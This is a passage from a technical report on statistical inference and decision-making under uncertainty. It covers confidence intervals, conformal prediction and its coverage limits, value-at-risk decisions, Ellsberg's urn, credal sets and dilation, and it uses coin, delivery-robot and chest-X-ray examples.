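In 1937 the statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals. A 95% procedure computes an interval from each dataset. Over repeated samples, at least 95% of these intervals must contain the true value of the unknown quantity, whatever that value is. The share that contain it is the procedure's coverage. If a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, a standard procedure gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.97 for θ, the coin's long-run share of heads. Neyman held that the 95% does not apply to this particular interval, because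 θ is a fixed number that either lies in it or doesn't.

Intervals still show a difference between the untested coin and the tested one that a single probability leaves out. The interval for the untested coin runs from 0 to 1, while 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses give the tested coin an interval from about 0.48 to 0.52.

The coverage figure, however, can be badly misleading about a particular interval. Suppose a sensor's readings fall anywhere within 50 cm of an object's true position, with all errors equally likely, and a robot reports the interval between two readings. The readings land on opposite sides of the object half the time, so the procedure has 50% coverage wherever the object is. But if the readings are 60 cm apart, they must be on opposite sides, so the interval contains the object. If they are 1 cm apart, only about 1% of such intervals contain it. The robot can tell these cases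 apart because it can see the gap between its readings, but the 50% figure doesn't take the gap into account. A frequentist can fix this by calculating coverage separately for each size of gap, but only after noticing that the gap matters.

### Wald's minimax rule and complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald extended this way of thinking from intervals to decisions. A decision rule δ assigns an action to every possible dataset D. Its risk at θ is its average loss L over the datasets that θ would produce:

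$$R(\theta,\delta)=\sum_D p(D\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,\delta(D))$$

A minimax rule is one whose highest risk, over all values of θ, is as low as possible. Nobody needs a prior to define it. For example, suppose the task is to estimate θ from the number of heads, X, in 100 tosses, and the loss is the squared error:

| Estimate of θ | Risk at θ = 0.01 | Risk at θ = 0.4 | Risk at θ = 0.5 | Highest risk |
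|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/100 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| (X + 5)/110 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 0.4, whatever the data | 0.1521 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The second rule is minimax. Its worst case is slightly better than the first rule's, but it is about 21 times worse than the first when the coin almost never lands heads. It gives exactly the estimate that a Bayesian with a Beta(5, 5) prior would give.

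Wald's complete class theorem explains this. It states that, under some technical conditions, for any decision rule there is a rule that is Bayesian for some prior, or a limit of such rules, whose risk is at least as low at every θ. So a frequentist who cares only about risk can restrict herself to Bayesian rules and their limits without agreeing that probability is a degree of belief.

The theorem doesn't help her choose among them. The third rule in the table ignores the data completely, yet it is Bayesian for someone who is certain that θ is 0.4. No other rule is at least as good everywhere, because no other rule has zero risk at 0.4. Wald's risks also depend on the probabilities p(D | θ), which come from a model, so if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the figures for the first two rules are wrong.

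### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor into a prediction set, which gives several possible outcomes in place of a single prediction. It needs no model of how the data arise, only an assumption about their order. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed it from the late 1990s.

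Suppose the delivery robot has a classifier that looks at an image of the path and gives probabilities to "clear", "person" and "vehicle". The split version of the method, with an error rate of 10%, works like this:

1. Train the classifier on one body of data and then leave it alone.
2. Take 99 new cases with known outcomes. Score each one by how badly the truth fitted the prediction, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true outcome.
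3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The rank comes from 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
4. For each new image, report every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set contains every outcome with a probability of at least 15%. An image with 97% for "clear" gets the set {clear}, and one with 55% for "clear" and 40% for "person" gets {clear, person}. The 99 cases, called calibration cases, are used only to set the threshold, so the classifier's probabilities may still be badly calibrated.

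The proof assumes that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The order therefore carries no information, and the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th (ignoring ties). The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens exactly when the new score ranks 90th or lower among all 100. So

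$$\Pr(\text{truth in set})=\frac{90}{100}$$

This argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier gives high scores on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. Too little calibration data also enlarges the sets. With eight calibration cases, the required rank is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to report every outcome. This is a crude way to indicate ignorance, but it requires no prior.

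### What the 90% is an average over

The 90% is an average over both the new case and the calibration cases. As an extreme example, suppose that a person stands at exactly one of 101 crossings, chosen at random. The robot calibrates on the first 100 with a target error rate of 1/101, scoring a clear path 0 and a person 1. Before it sets out, the probability that its prediction set for the last crossing will miss the truth is 1/101, as the theorem requires. But if the first 100 crossings are clear, that set is {clear}, even though the person is certain to be at the last crossing.

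Nothing so drastic can happen when the cases are independent draws from one fixed process. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage then varies across sets of 99 calibration cases according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets leave the robot with less than 85% coverage over all its future cases. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. Alternatively, the robot can use the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, which gives it a 97% chance of at least 90% coverage but makes its prediction sets larger.

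Full conformal prediction lacks this protection. It uses all the data for both training and calibration, and refits the model for every possible outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which roughly 10% of large datasets give zero coverage, although average coverage across datasets is still at least 90%.

More calibration cases do not help with the other average, the one over new cases. Suppose that nine in ten of the robot's crossings are in daylight, and that its sets contain the truth in 95% of daylight cases but only 45% of night cases. Then

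$$0.9\times 0.95+0.1\times 0.45=0.90$$

and the guarantee holds. In 1,000 cases there are 100 misses, 55 of them at night. Somebody who meets the robot only at night has no use for the average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point with a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall and could still be wrong for every patient under 25.

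Average coverage can hide failures on rare outcomes in the same way. If a person is on the path in 1% of cases and the path is otherwise clear, a robot that always reports {clear} has 99% coverage but misses every person.

### Why no method can cover every case

It would be better to have 90% coverage for each combination of features the robot might see. Methods that assume nothing about the data's distribution can't usefully provide this when the features are continuous, as light level is.

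The proof compares the real world with one that is identical except that one case in a million has exactly the features x and the outcome y, where x is any combination of features and y is any outcome. Exact combinations of continuous features never otherwise repeat, so in the second world the outcome at x is always y. A method with 90% coverage in every case must therefore include y in its set at x at least 90% of the time in the second world. But 99 cases from that world almost never contain an added one, so the method gets practically the same data as in the real world and must include y at x about as often there. Because the added cases can be arbitrarily rare and y can be any outcome, the real-world set at x must include each possible outcome with a probability of at least 90%.

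If the outcome is a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that one could do equally well by ignoring the data and reporting every possible outcome with a probability of 90% and none with a probability of 10%. This applies even when the real distribution is smooth and simple, because the method's guarantee must also hold when it isn't.

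Barber and colleagues considered the weaker goal of 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99%. Misses then make up at most 1% of all cases, so even if they all fall in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, 90% of that group is still covered. With 99 calibration cases, this means using the highest score as the threshold. They prove that no method with this guarantee for every such group can produce meaningfully shorter intervals on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome given the features.

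These theorems apply to methods that must work for every distribution. An analyst who assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the features can get close to case-by-case coverage as data accumulate, but has to defend that assumption.

### Repairs and what they cost

If designers can name the groups that matter, they can give each one its own threshold. Calibrating separately on day and night cases guarantees 90% coverage in both, but it takes more data. Of 99 calibration cases, about ten will be at night. Roughly one calibration set in three will have eight or fewer night cases, and the robot's night sets will then contain every option. With exactly ten night cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and there is still an 11% chance that coverage at night is below 80%.

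Designers can also set a separate threshold for each outcome, so that the sets include "person" in at least 90% of the cases where a person is present. If a person is present in one case in a hundred, designers need about 900 cases to collect the minimum of nine with a person. In either version, the guarantee covers only groups that somebody listed beforehand, so if nobody listed fog, coverage in fog could be at any level.

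Groups may also overlap. Barber and colleagues handle this by finding a threshold for every sufficiently common group that contains the new case and using the highest. This can work well if the family of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. One natural family consists of all groups of cases within some distance of a given point in the space of features. If the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data, then with 99 data points and 199 or more features (a small camera image has thousands), requiring coverage for every common group in this family is as hard as requiring it for every common group of any kind.

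Changing conditions break exchangeability. If night cases go from 10% to 40% of the total in winter, the robot's overall coverage drops from 90% to 75%, even though its coverage by day and by night hasn't changed. Designers who know the new proportions can reweight the calibration cases, giving each night case a weight of 4 and each day case a weight of 2/3. This restores the 90% average, but 1,000 cases then carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. Reweighting also fails if the new night cases differ from those in the calibration set.

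Another repair adjusts the threshold after each case the robot handles. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method of this kind in 2021. In one simple version, the threshold rises by 0.045 after each miss and falls by 0.005 after each success. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because a threshold above 1 never misses and a threshold below 0 always does. The rises and falls must therefore nearly cancel, which takes one miss for every nine successes. After 1,000 cases, the share of misses is within about 2 percentage points of 10%, for any sequence of cases.

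This guarantee is impressive, but it requires the robot to learn the truth after every prediction, and the robot may discover that it failed to detect a person by hitting them. The guarantee is also an average over time. A threshold that has adapted to daylight is too low at dusk, so the robot makes a run of mistakes before the threshold adjusts, and is then overcautious after dawn. A method that repeatedly included every possible outcome in nine predictions and no outcomes in the tenth would also have a miss rate of 10%.

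### From coverage to action

Acting on a calibrated predictor's probabilities is optimal only on average, and only compared with other ways of using those probabilities. This guarantee can be weak. In the day and night example, a perfectly calibrated classifier reports 90% confidence in every answer, but is right in 95% of daylight cases and 45% of night cases. Under the earlier payoffs (1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining), answering is worth 0.5 by day and −4.5 at night, which averages to 0 over all cases. An agent that sees only the 90% can't do better than break even. An agent that also knows whether it is day or night can abstain at night and earn an average of 0.45 per case.

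Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask what an agent needs to know if it cares about a guaranteed level of utility instead of the average. Let Y be the unknown outcome and x the features. The value at risk of an action is the highest utility that it reaches with a probability of at least 1 − α:

$$V_\alpha(a\mid x)=\sup\{v:\Pr(u(a,Y)\ge v\mid x)\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

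An agent that wants the highest value at risk can work from a prediction set C and choose the action with the best worst case in the set:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\min_{y\in C}u(a,y)$$

If C contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, the agent gets at least this worst-case utility with at least the same probability. Simeone gives a short proof that the agent loses nothing by using a well-chosen set. The proof starts with the action that has the highest value at risk and defines C as all the outcomes in which that action gives at least that value. C has the required probability by the definition of value at risk, and the action's worst case in C is at least its value at risk. No other action can have a better worst case in C, because it would then have a higher value at risk.

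Kiyani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for 1 − α coverage that holds on average over all cases, as in conformal prediction. This optimality is stronger than calibration offers, because the comparison is with an agent that knows the full distribution. But finding the ideal sets also requires knowing the full distribution, so in practice their algorithm shapes the sets using a classifier's estimated probabilities and then calibrates the sets on held-out data. If the data are exchangeable, the promised utility level holds in at least 1 − α of cases even when the estimates are bad, though bad estimates may lower that level. The failures may also be concentrated at night. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for particular groups, outcomes and actions mostly to future work.

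They tested the algorithm on chest X-rays from a public database. Each image belonged to one of four conditions, and the system had to choose one of four actions with these utilities:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

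Suppose the system gives a patient a 60% probability of being normal and a 40% probability of having COVID-19. Taking no action has an average utility of 6 and testing has 5.6, so an agent that maximizes average utility sends the patient home. If the prediction set is {normal, COVID-19}, the worst-case utility is 0 for taking no action and 4 for testing, so an agent that maximizes worst-case utility over the set orders a test.

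In the experiment, maximizing average utility with a calibrated model led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The set-based method, with α = 0.02, reduced this to below 10% and lost less than 5% of average utility. That is a good trade for most patients, but part of the difference comes from the utilities. The table gives a missed case of COVID-19 a utility of 0, only 4 points below an unnecessary test on a healthy patient. If a missed case had a utility of −10, an agent choosing between no action and testing would need to be 75% sure that the patient was normal, instead of 57%, before choosing no action. The first agent maximized the utilities it was given, so someone who finds its choices alarming may simply disagree with those utilities.

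An agent that maximizes value at risk can also be more reckless than one that maximizes average utility. Suppose the robot gives a 5% probability to a person being on the path, and α is 0.1. The set {clear} has enough coverage, and proceeding has a worst-case utility of 1 within that set, so the robot proceeds. A robot that maximizes average utility stops, because proceeding has an average utility of 1 − 101 × 0.05 = −4.05. The first robot would proceed even if hitting a person had a utility of −100,000 instead of −100. As Simeone notes, value at risk limits how often things go wrong but doesn't account for how badly. He suggests looking at the average over the worst α share of outcomes, which is a form of distributionally robust optimization. That average is −49.5 for proceeding here, so the robot would stop.

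Choosing α below 1/101 would also solve the problem here, but then the robot needs at least 100 calibration cases before its sets can leave out anything. (Robots in several experiments have used prediction sets to decide when to ask a person for help.)

### Steinhardt, Yudkowsky and Gelman

In 2014 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote a deliberately one-sided defence of frequentist methods. He said Dutch book arguments didn't move him because he would rather spend his time trying to match reality than to be internally consistent. He compared them to interrupting a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars to ask for a check that no subset of the trades loses money. He also argued that the complete class theorem identifies Bayesian rules as local optima. Someone who needs a good rule may prefer one that is close to the best over one that merely can't be improved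 everywhere at once.

His main evidence came from online learning, in which a program makes predictions one at a time and pays a penalty for each error. Suppose N advisers recommend a horse before every race. The program gives each adviser a weight, cuts the weights of those who do badly, and picks whose advice to follow at random in proportion to the weights. If the penalty per race is between 0 and 1, a standard result for such methods bounds the expected average penalty over T races:

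$$\text{program's average}\;\le\;\text{best adviser's average}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

With a billion advisers, the last term is 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.01 after 100,000. The races needn't be independent or similar, and an adversary could fix the results, as long as he can't see the program's random draws in advance. Steinhardt used this to answer the common criticism that frequentist methods depend on strong assumptions about the data.

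Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a prominent defender of Bayesian reasoning, replied that Steinhardt was attacking the wrong target. He sees Bayesianism as a background theory of what makes reasoning correct, which leaves Bayesians free to use any algorithm that works. When a frequentist algorithm works, he thinks there should be a Bayesian explanation. He argued that a method that inherently allows Dutch books must be giving some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. He added that neural networks have solved many problems, but this does not make them a sound theory of knowledge. Steinhardt asked why everything should have a Bayesian explanation. He said that he had once shared Yudkowsky's view and slowly abandoned it because it was not the most productive way of looking at the world.

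They were partly arguing about different things, since a standard for ideal reasoning and a tool for limited reasoners can both be good. Their positions also overlap mathematically. Steinhardt noted that if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the strategy with the guaranteed bound is ordinary Bayesian updating. For the agent that allowed a coin only a 0.4 or a 0.7 chance of heads, this means that its total penalty on any sequence of tosses is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, above that of its better hypothesis. So the agent met a frequentist guarantee even while it became certain of 0.4 by tossing a fair coin, because the guarantee only compares it with the better of its two hypotheses, both of which were wrong.

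Another participant in the discussion observed that the choice of advisers plays much the same role as a prior. If the advisers include every possible sequence of T yes-or-no forecasts, then N is 2^T and the last term of the bound is 0.59 however long the program runs, which is higher than the expected error rate of 0.5 from tossing a coin.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued more generally that every guarantee comes from an assumption. Someone who says that her method has a guarantee and a rival's doesn't is therefore saying that she has made an assumption and the rival hasn't. Readers correctly objected that the online bounds hold for every possible sequence, but those bounds guarantee only that the program will do nearly as well as its best adviser. To conclude that it will do well, someone has to assume that one of the advisers is good. Conformal prediction gives an absolute figure,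 but the figure depends on assuming exchangeability, which calibration cases collected in summer can't establish for the winter.

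## Deciding when no single probability is justified

Before a coin has been tossed, a Bayesian needs a prior that no data support, and a frequentist has no data from which to estimate the probability of heads. A decision-maker could instead keep the full range of probabilities consistent with the evidence and choose actions by a rule that works with a range. The best-known argument for this approach is a thought experiment about bets.

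### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. A person chooses between the two bets in the top half of this table, and then between the two in the bottom half. Every bet pays the same prize.

| Bet wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
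| | |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

The usual choices are red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow. No single probability distribution fits both. Preferring red to black requires p(red) > p(black). The other preference requires

$$p(\text{black})+p(\text{yellow})>p(\text{red})+p(\text{yellow})$$

and subtracting p(yellow) from both sides gives p(black) > p(red). The choices also break Savage's assumption that a ranking should ignore states in which both actions have the same result. A yellow ball loses both of the top bets and wins both of the bottom ones, so it should not affect either choice, and without it the two choices are the same.

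In 2015, Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets surveyed 39 experiments of this type and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects avoided unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Who fills the urn doesn't seem to matter much. *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) compared four ways of producing unknown odds and found no statistically significant differences in people's attitudes toward them.

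### Unknown odds and two-stage lotteries

One explanation for why people avoid betting on an urn with unknown contents is that they can't do the arithmetic. The bet resembles a two-stage lottery, where chance first decides what goes into the urn and then which ball comes out. Someone who can't combine the stages into one probability might avoid both the urn and the lottery.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns of ten balls, each red or black. The first urn held five of each colour, and the second had unknown contents. In the third, the number of red balls was set by a ticket drawn at random from tickets numbered 0 to 10. The fourth was all red or all black, with equal probability. Subjects chose which colour to bet on for each urn, so they had no reason to suspect that the experimenter had stacked the unknown urn against them. They then named the lowest price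 at which they would sell each bet. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 subjects and 20 dollars for another 38. The first, third and fourth urns each give a 50% chance of winning, so anyone who combines the probabilities of the stages correctly should price them equally.

*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) describes a similar test in France with two-ball urns and a €50 prize. Of the 115 subjects, 75 were advanced students at an elite engineering school.

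| Subjects | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Valued known and unknown odds equally | 28 of 142 | 30 of 115 |
| Of these, also valued all the 50% bets equally | 22 | 13 |
| Valued known and unknown odds differently | 114 of 142 | 85 of 115 |
| Of these, valued all the 50% bets equally | 1 | 4 |

In Halevy's data, almost nobody who handled the two-stage lotteries correctly cared whether the odds were unknown. This suggests that ambiguity aversion comes from bad arithmetic. The French data show a weaker link between the two. All four exceptions in the last row were engineering students who disliked unknown odds, and the engineers were less likely than the other students to be indifferent to them (20% against 37.5%). *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports a much stronger link when the second layer of uncertainty is subjective than when it has stated odds.

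A correlation can't show which attitude causes the other, so Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, tried to change one of them. They taught some students at the University of Hamburg to combine the stages of a lottery, and taught the others Dutch grammar. Each student then bet on and against events that depended on two-stage lotteries, envelopes with unknown contents or share prices in Hong Kong. For each bet, the researchers found the known chance of winning that the student considered equally good. If the chances for betting on and against an event add up to less than 1, the student is averse to that kind of uncertainty.

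Among the students who had learned grammar, aversion to two-stage lotteries and aversion to unknown envelopes correlated at 0.64. The lottery lessons removed nearly all the aversion to two-stage lotteries but left the aversion to unknown odds basically unchanged for both the envelopes and the shares. This is good evidence that people don't avoid unknown odds merely because they can't multiply, though avoiding them could still be a mistake of another kind.

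### Credal sets and the worst case

The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of belief without single probabilities in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. For Ellsberg's urn, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red 1/3, black x and yellow 2/3 − x, with x from 0 to 2/3.

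In Walley's theory, a person may have one price at which she would buy a bet and a higher one at which she would sell it. For a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black, she would pay nothing and sell for 2/3. Between those prices she does neither. Dutch book arguments assume that she buys and sells at the same price, and Walley's theory drops that assumption. She still can't suffer a sure loss, because none of her trades has a negative expected value under any distribution in her set.

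Choosing the set of priors takes care. Suppose that the set for the untested coin contains every Beta(a, b) distribution. However the tosses land, some priors in the set are stubborn enough to keep the probability of heads near 0, and others keep it near 1, so the agent never learns. In 1996 Walley proposed using only the priors with a fixed total a + b = s. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss then ranges over

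$$\frac{h}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{h+s}{n+s}$$

With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 for an untossed coin and 0.67 to 0.83 after 8 heads in 10 tosses. For a coin with 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses, it is 0.4995 to 0.5005. The two coins from the start of this report therefore get different predictions, although somebody still has to choose s.

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning should adopt credal sets and similar tools because a single distribution cannot fully express ignorance. They also argue that Bayesian posteriors may look alike whether a predictor has no knowledge or weak evidence. The predictive probabilities can indeed look alike, but the whole posterior differs sharply between the two coins. They acknowledge that priors over priors could address some of their complaints,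 but think these take too much computation in large problems. Researchers in their field often reduce a credal set to its centre to compare it with ordinary predictions, and an agent that acts on the centre alone is using a single probability again.

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing actions. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, which takes the action whose lowest expected utility over the set P is highest:

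$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)$$

They also gave axioms, weaker than those of expected utility, that lead to this rule. With a prize worth 1, the worst-case expected values of Ellsberg's bets are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red or yellow, and 2/3 for black or yellow. The rule therefore ranks red above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, which matches the usual choices. A variant uses a weighted average of the best and worst cases, and it still ranks red above black as long as the worst case has more than half the weight.

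### Weighing the distributions instead

Maxmin gives a far-fetched distribution as much influence as a likely one if both are in the set. The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives each distribution p a weight μ(p):

$$V(a)=\sum_p \mu(p)\,\phi\!\left(\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)\right)$$

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downwards, like a square root, the agent dislikes actions whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. Suppose Ellsberg's 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal weight, and φ is the square root. A bet on red then scores 0.58 and a bet on black 0.41, while a bet on black or yellow scores 0.82 and a bet on red or yellow 0.79, so the agent again makes the usual choices.

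The delivery robot example shows how the rules differ. The robot earns 1 for a clear crossing and loses 100 if a person is there. Suppose one model, with weight w, assigns probability 1 to a person being behind the hedge, and all the others assign probability 0.

| Rule | When the robot proceeds |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | w is below 1/101 |
| Smooth model with φ(x) = −exp(−x/20) | w is below about 1/3,000 |
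| Maxmin | The set leaves out the model with the person |

The smooth model avoids a sudden switch from ignoring a model to letting it determine the decision. But μ is a prior over distributions, and someone who couldn't justify a prior over the bias of a coin may have no better grounds for choosing μ. Someone also has to choose the curvature of φ, and a gentler curve would let the robot proceed at higher values of w.

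### Letting the data set the size

A credal set can come from data instead of from a set of priors. Simeone starts with the observed frequencies and includes every distribution within a distance r of them. One measure is the total variation distance, which for two outcomes is simply the difference between the two probabilities of heads. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed process with k possible outcomes, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ when

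$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For two outcomes and 95% confidence, r is 0.47 with 10 observations, 0.15 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. Choosing the action with the best worst case over such a set is called distributionally robust optimization. It applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to a set that shrinks as data arrive.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 80% of its tosses, and an agent can take or decline an even-money bet of 1 on heads. An agent who uses the plug-in estimate treats the observed 80% as the true probability.

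| Tosses | Credal set for heads | Plug-in value of betting | Worst-case value | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.60 | −0.34 | Decline |
| 100 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Bet |
| 1,000 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 | Bet |

The plug-in value is the same in every row, so the agent can't tell from it that the top row is a guess. The agent can tell from the worst-case value, which Simeone proves is also a certificate, a figure that the agent's true average utility will rarely fall below. If the true distribution is in the set, the lowest expected utility over the set can't exceed the true expected utility. The true value can therefore fall below the certificate only if the set doesn't contain the true distribution, which has a probability of at most δ.

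The plug-in estimate has no such protection. With plenty of data, the estimate for a fixed action is too high about half the time. Choosing between actions makes this worse. If ten actions are equally good and an agent estimates each from separate data, the highest estimate is too high unless all ten are too low, so the true value of the action it picks will be below the estimate about 99.9% of the time. The certificate avoids this problem because a set that contains the true distribution bounds the value of every action at once.

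The certificate concerns the average utility of an action, so an agent with a certificate of 0.51 can still lose its next bet. The 95% describes how often the method works over many datasets, as it does for a confidence interval. It also depends on the draws coming from the same process as the next case.

### How much depends on the set

Worst-case rules can be extremely cautious. A maxmin agent whose probabilities for heads range from 0 to 1 declines a bet that wins 100 if the untested coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. If nobody else tosses the coin, the agent never gets the data that would narrow that range, so it keeps declining the bet.

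The shape of the set can matter more than the amount of data. Suppose the delivery robot has seen only clear crossings and needs the worst-case probability of a person to be below 1/101. With the total variation set and 95% confidence, it needs about 22,000 crossings. Another set contains every rate of people on the path that would produce an unbroken run of clear crossings at least 5% of the time. With this set, the robot needs 302 crossings, while the Bayesian robot with a flat prior needed 100. Both sets have the promised 95% coverage, but the total variation set is larger than necessary for rare events. Simeone reports that, with large samples, sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence give the highest certificates among methods that keep disappointment equally rare.

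The decision-maker must also choose how much confidence to require. *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th Kind* (Hamze Bajgiran, Batlle Franch and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps each hypothesis under which the observed data are at least α times as probable as under the best-fitting one, and then prepares for the worst case among those. For 8 heads in 10 tosses, α = 0.5 keeps probabilities of heads from 0.63 to 0.92, and the agent accepts an even-money bet on heads. With α = 0.01 the range is 0.33 to 0.99, and the agent declines. As α goes from near 0 to near 1, the method goes from being about as robust and inaccurate as ignoring the data to being about as accurate and fragile as the single best fit. The paper suggests setting α to give a desired confidence level, which is a more familiar number but still has to be chosen.

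Changing the size of a set of priors doesn't help if every prior in it rules out the truth. The agent that allowed a coin only a 0.4 or a 0.7 chance of heads could replace its single prior with a set of priors that give 0.4 anything from a 1% to a 99% probability. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, updating any of these priors would make the agent practically certain of 0.4. The range of probabilities would then be so narrow that it looked like knowledge, even though the true chance of heads is 0.5.

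### Dilation and reversed plans

Free information never hurts a Bayesian, as Good proved, but it can hurt an agent with a credal set. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, the untested coin, and hides both. The probability that the fair coin shows heads is 0.5. She then reveals only whether the two coins match. If θ is the untested coin's chance of heads,

$$p(\text{fair coin heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\tfrac12\theta}{\tfrac12\theta+\tfrac12(1-\theta)}=\theta$$

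and if the coins differ, the probability is 1 − θ. With θ anywhere from 0 to 1, the agent's probability for the fair coin goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever answer it hears. This widening is called dilation.

The agent can now take a bet that wins 1.2 if the fair coin lands heads and loses 1 otherwise. Before the agent hears the answer, the bet has an expected value of 0.1. After either answer, its lowest expected value across the agent's set of distributions is −1, so a maxmin agent that updates every distribution in the set will decline. If it foresees this, it should pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer. A Bayesian with a flat prior keeps the probability of heads at 0.5 throughout and takes the bet.

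The same kind of agent can reverse its plans, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. In Ellsberg's urn, it prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Suppose it pays a small fee to exchange a ticket on red or yellow for one on black or yellow, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so it pays another fee to exchange the ticket back. If the ball had been yellow, either ticket would have won, and the first fee would have been wasted. Either way, the agent would have done better to keep its original ticket.

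Some defenders of credal sets accept dilation as correct, because learning that the two coins matched ties the fair coin's result to that of a coin about which nobody knows anything. This may describe the evidence accurately, but the agent still passes up a good bet.

Another reply is that the agent should choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. The plan "take the bet whatever the answer" is worth 0.1 under every distribution in the original set, so hearing the answer does not make an agent that follows it worse off. The agent must then be willing to carry out the plan even if it looks bad when judged by its worst case after updating on the answer. This is easier for a program than for a person, because a program can commit itself in advance.

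In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted the sets of probabilities so that plans and later choices always agree. If the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow, the set must combine every allowed probability of "not yellow" with every allowed probability of red given "not yellow". One such combination makes red certain, so the worst-case probability of black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 0. The agent then gives up Ellsberg's choice, even though it knows that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

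A related problem arises with sets built from data. A robot with 1,000 observations has a radius of 0.05. If it sorts them into ten lighting conditions with 100 observations each, the radius becomes 0.15 in every condition. For a bet on an event that happens 80% of the time in all ten conditions, taking the light into account lowers the certificate from 0.51 to 0.30, whatever the light is. The robot can keep the higher figure by ignoring the light, but then it must assume that the light doesn't matter.

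### Whether the usual choices are a mistake

Bayesians have argued that someone who avoids Ellsberg's unknown odds is making an error, however natural it feels. The choices can't be ordinary caution about risk. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, points out that the variance of a bet with two results depends only on the average probability of winning. If that average is 1/3, a bet on black has exactly the same variance as a bet on red. (The same was true of the bets on the two coins.)

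In 1961 Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, gave a more practical argument. Someone who dislikes betting on black can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn holds b black balls, the chance of winning is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{b}{90}+\frac12\cdot\frac{60-b}{90}=\frac13$$

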